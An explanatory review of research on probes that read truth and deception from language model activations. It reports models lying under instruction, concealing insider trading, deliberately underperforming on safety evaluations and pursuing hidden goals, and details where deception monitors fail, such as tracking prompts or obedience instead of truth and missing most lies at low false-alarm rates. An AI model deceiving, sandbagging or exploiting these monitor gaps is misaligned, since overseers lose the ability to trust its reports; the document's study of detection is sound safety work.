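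### Probes under deceptive instructions

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues told models to judge statements honestly, to judge them deceptively, or simply to judge them. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 10% on affirmative statements and from 93% to 32% on negated ones. Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the instruction on affirmative statements, where 92% of its verdicts were still correct.

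Long and colleagues trained probes to predict whether Llama and Gemma would answer "True" or "False". The probes worked under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions, best at around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Features from sparse autoencoders hardly differed between the honest and neutral instructions but shifted sharply under the deceptive one, mostly between layers 10 and 16 in Llama. The researchers infer that the model keeps the facts intact and reverses its answer late.

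That may be right, but these probes can't show it. The researchers fitted new probes for each instruction, using the instructed answer as the label. When a model lies every time, its answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the answer also predicts the truth if its output is flipped.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a game. The prompt gives a model a secret, either 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations can't distinguish them. A Gemma-2-9B model trained with rewards deceived the rival every time. On rival conversations, a probe fitted only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value at the last layer, and one fitted on both kinds of conversation had an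 AUROC of 1.000.

A researcher with only the first probe could easily conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth internally. The second probe shows that the truth was still readable, though perhaps only as a copy of the prompt. Refitting a probe can also cause a false alarm. An ally-only probe that Jayabahu refitted for one reworded prompt in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted only once, on a standard prompt, scored 0.986 on the same conversations.

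### Deception probes on a model's own answers

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect deception itself. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they then tested the probes on answers in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. The probes had not been given labelled examples of those situations, and Jayabahu reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

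One of their training sets explains much about later results. It puts the same true scientific statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. The set contains no false statements, so a probe trained on it can learn to detect the instruction, or the state the instruction puts the model in, but the training does not reward detecting truth.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested this probe and others on models playing people with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. Their dataset has 8,916 answers from three models. At first, every false answer followed a role prompt and every true one followed a prompt for a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the role prompt. In a separate test, the wrong answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the right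 one did not. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "[11]" and "(13)". These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same role prompt | Right answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, both polarities | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
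| Characters with a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| The researchers' own training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe in the second row can't tell true from false once the prompt is the same, as we would expect of a probe for the instruction. The last column is more worrying, because even the probe trained on plain facts tracked obedience instead of truth. The researchers' own probe was also trained on questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, where obeying means giving a false answer. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore no surprise, and the 0.976 is better evidence.

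Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the model is asserting a statement. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant, even when the model is openly playing a role, because the falsehood can mislead a user either way. This is reasonable for catching misinformation, but it doesn't distinguish a model that deceives from one that plays a flat-earther when told to.

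Al Zami and colleagues come closer to using two readings. They worked with Liars' Bench, Kretschmar and colleagues' 2025 collection of lies and honest answers. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it can answer. Among Llama's replies, 78 lies and 112 honest denials are exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

To get a truth reading, the researchers compared questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same denial of knowledge. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, did so narrowly in a third, and failed to in a fourth. To get something like a force reading, they compared the model's average vectors when it played deceptive characters with those when it played honest ones. On denials of knowledge, this direction mostly followed the wording.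 The sum of the two readings ranked lies better than an ordinary trained probe at the same depth in all four models, although in one model both the sum and the probe were near chance.

### A liar who says something true

Suppose a user asks a model to play a habitual liar, and the model says "Paris is in France". The model takes this to be true and isn't presenting it as its own claim, so it hasn't lied. The table shows what perfect probes of different kinds would output for this line, for a false line in the same role, and for a real lie told to a user who wants to know where Paris is.

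| What the probe detects | In the role: "Paris is in France" | In the role: "Paris is in Spain" | To a user who wants to know: "Paris is in Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | true | false | false |
| Instruction or readiness to deceive | deceptive | deceptive | deceptive, if such a lie leaves the same trace |
| Whether the reply is what the prompt calls for | no | yes | no |
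| Both truth and force | true, not asserted | false, not asserted | false and asserted: a lie |

A truth probe correctly leaves the liar's true line unflagged but can't distinguish the false line from the real lie. A deception probe wrongly flags the true line. A probe that tracks what the prompt calls for also groups that harmless line with the real lie, as the labels in the pretence data do. A probe found by contrast-consistent search might turn out to be any of these three, and a propositional probe would recover that Paris is in France without any verdict. Only the combination in the last row gets all three cases right, and nobody has built a reliable version of it.

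Real truth probes may not even match the results in their own row of the table. Ying's probes performed near chance after the request to pretend. Von Klinski's new probe did well with characters who sincerely hold false beliefs, which suggests that it would rank the true line correctly, but this may not carry over to a habitual liar, which is a different kind of role.

### What a developer can infer

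A high probe score is a reason to look at an answer more closely, if the developer has tested the probe on similar answers. It isn't evidence of an intention to deceive, because the probe may be responding to a role, an instruction or a broken formatting rule. A low score doesn't show that an answer is honest either. In tests by Al Zami and colleagues with a false-alarm rate of 1%, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies in any model. If 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, a detector that catches 47% of them also flags about 999 honest answers, so roughly one in 22 flagged answers is a lie.

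A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents under pressure, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 57% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% at a threshold that flagged 1%. *AgentDecept* also replayed transcripts from one model, Gemini, through another, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed the second model. Such a probe may be useful for classifying transcripts, but it can't show what Gemini represented as true.

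Results were much better in *Telling FIBS* (2026), where four probes detected politically motivated falsehoods with AUROCs of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. In the study's eight models trained to pursue hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.908 for one of the best probes and 0.913 for asking the model directly and measuring how far it leaned towards yes or no. Developers should therefore check whether a probe adds anything to a direct question.

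A truth probe that scores below chance on deceptive answers does not show that the model has lost or hidden the truth. A good first step is to fit a probe on honest and deceptive conversations together. If that probe succeeds, the truth can still be read from the model, though this would not show that the model uses it.

Testing a probe for dishonesty requires knowing what the model believes. Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving warn in *Did you lie?* (2026) that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs their lies are supposed to contradict. *Telling FIBS* has a possible example, a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The probe detected the model's denials of this goal with an AUROC of only 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the behaviour. The researchers conclude that without the example the model may not have believed it had the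 goal, and they have some other evidence for this. But if any missed lie can be reclassified afterwards as not a lie, no test can count against the probe, so researchers need to establish what the model believes before they run the probe.
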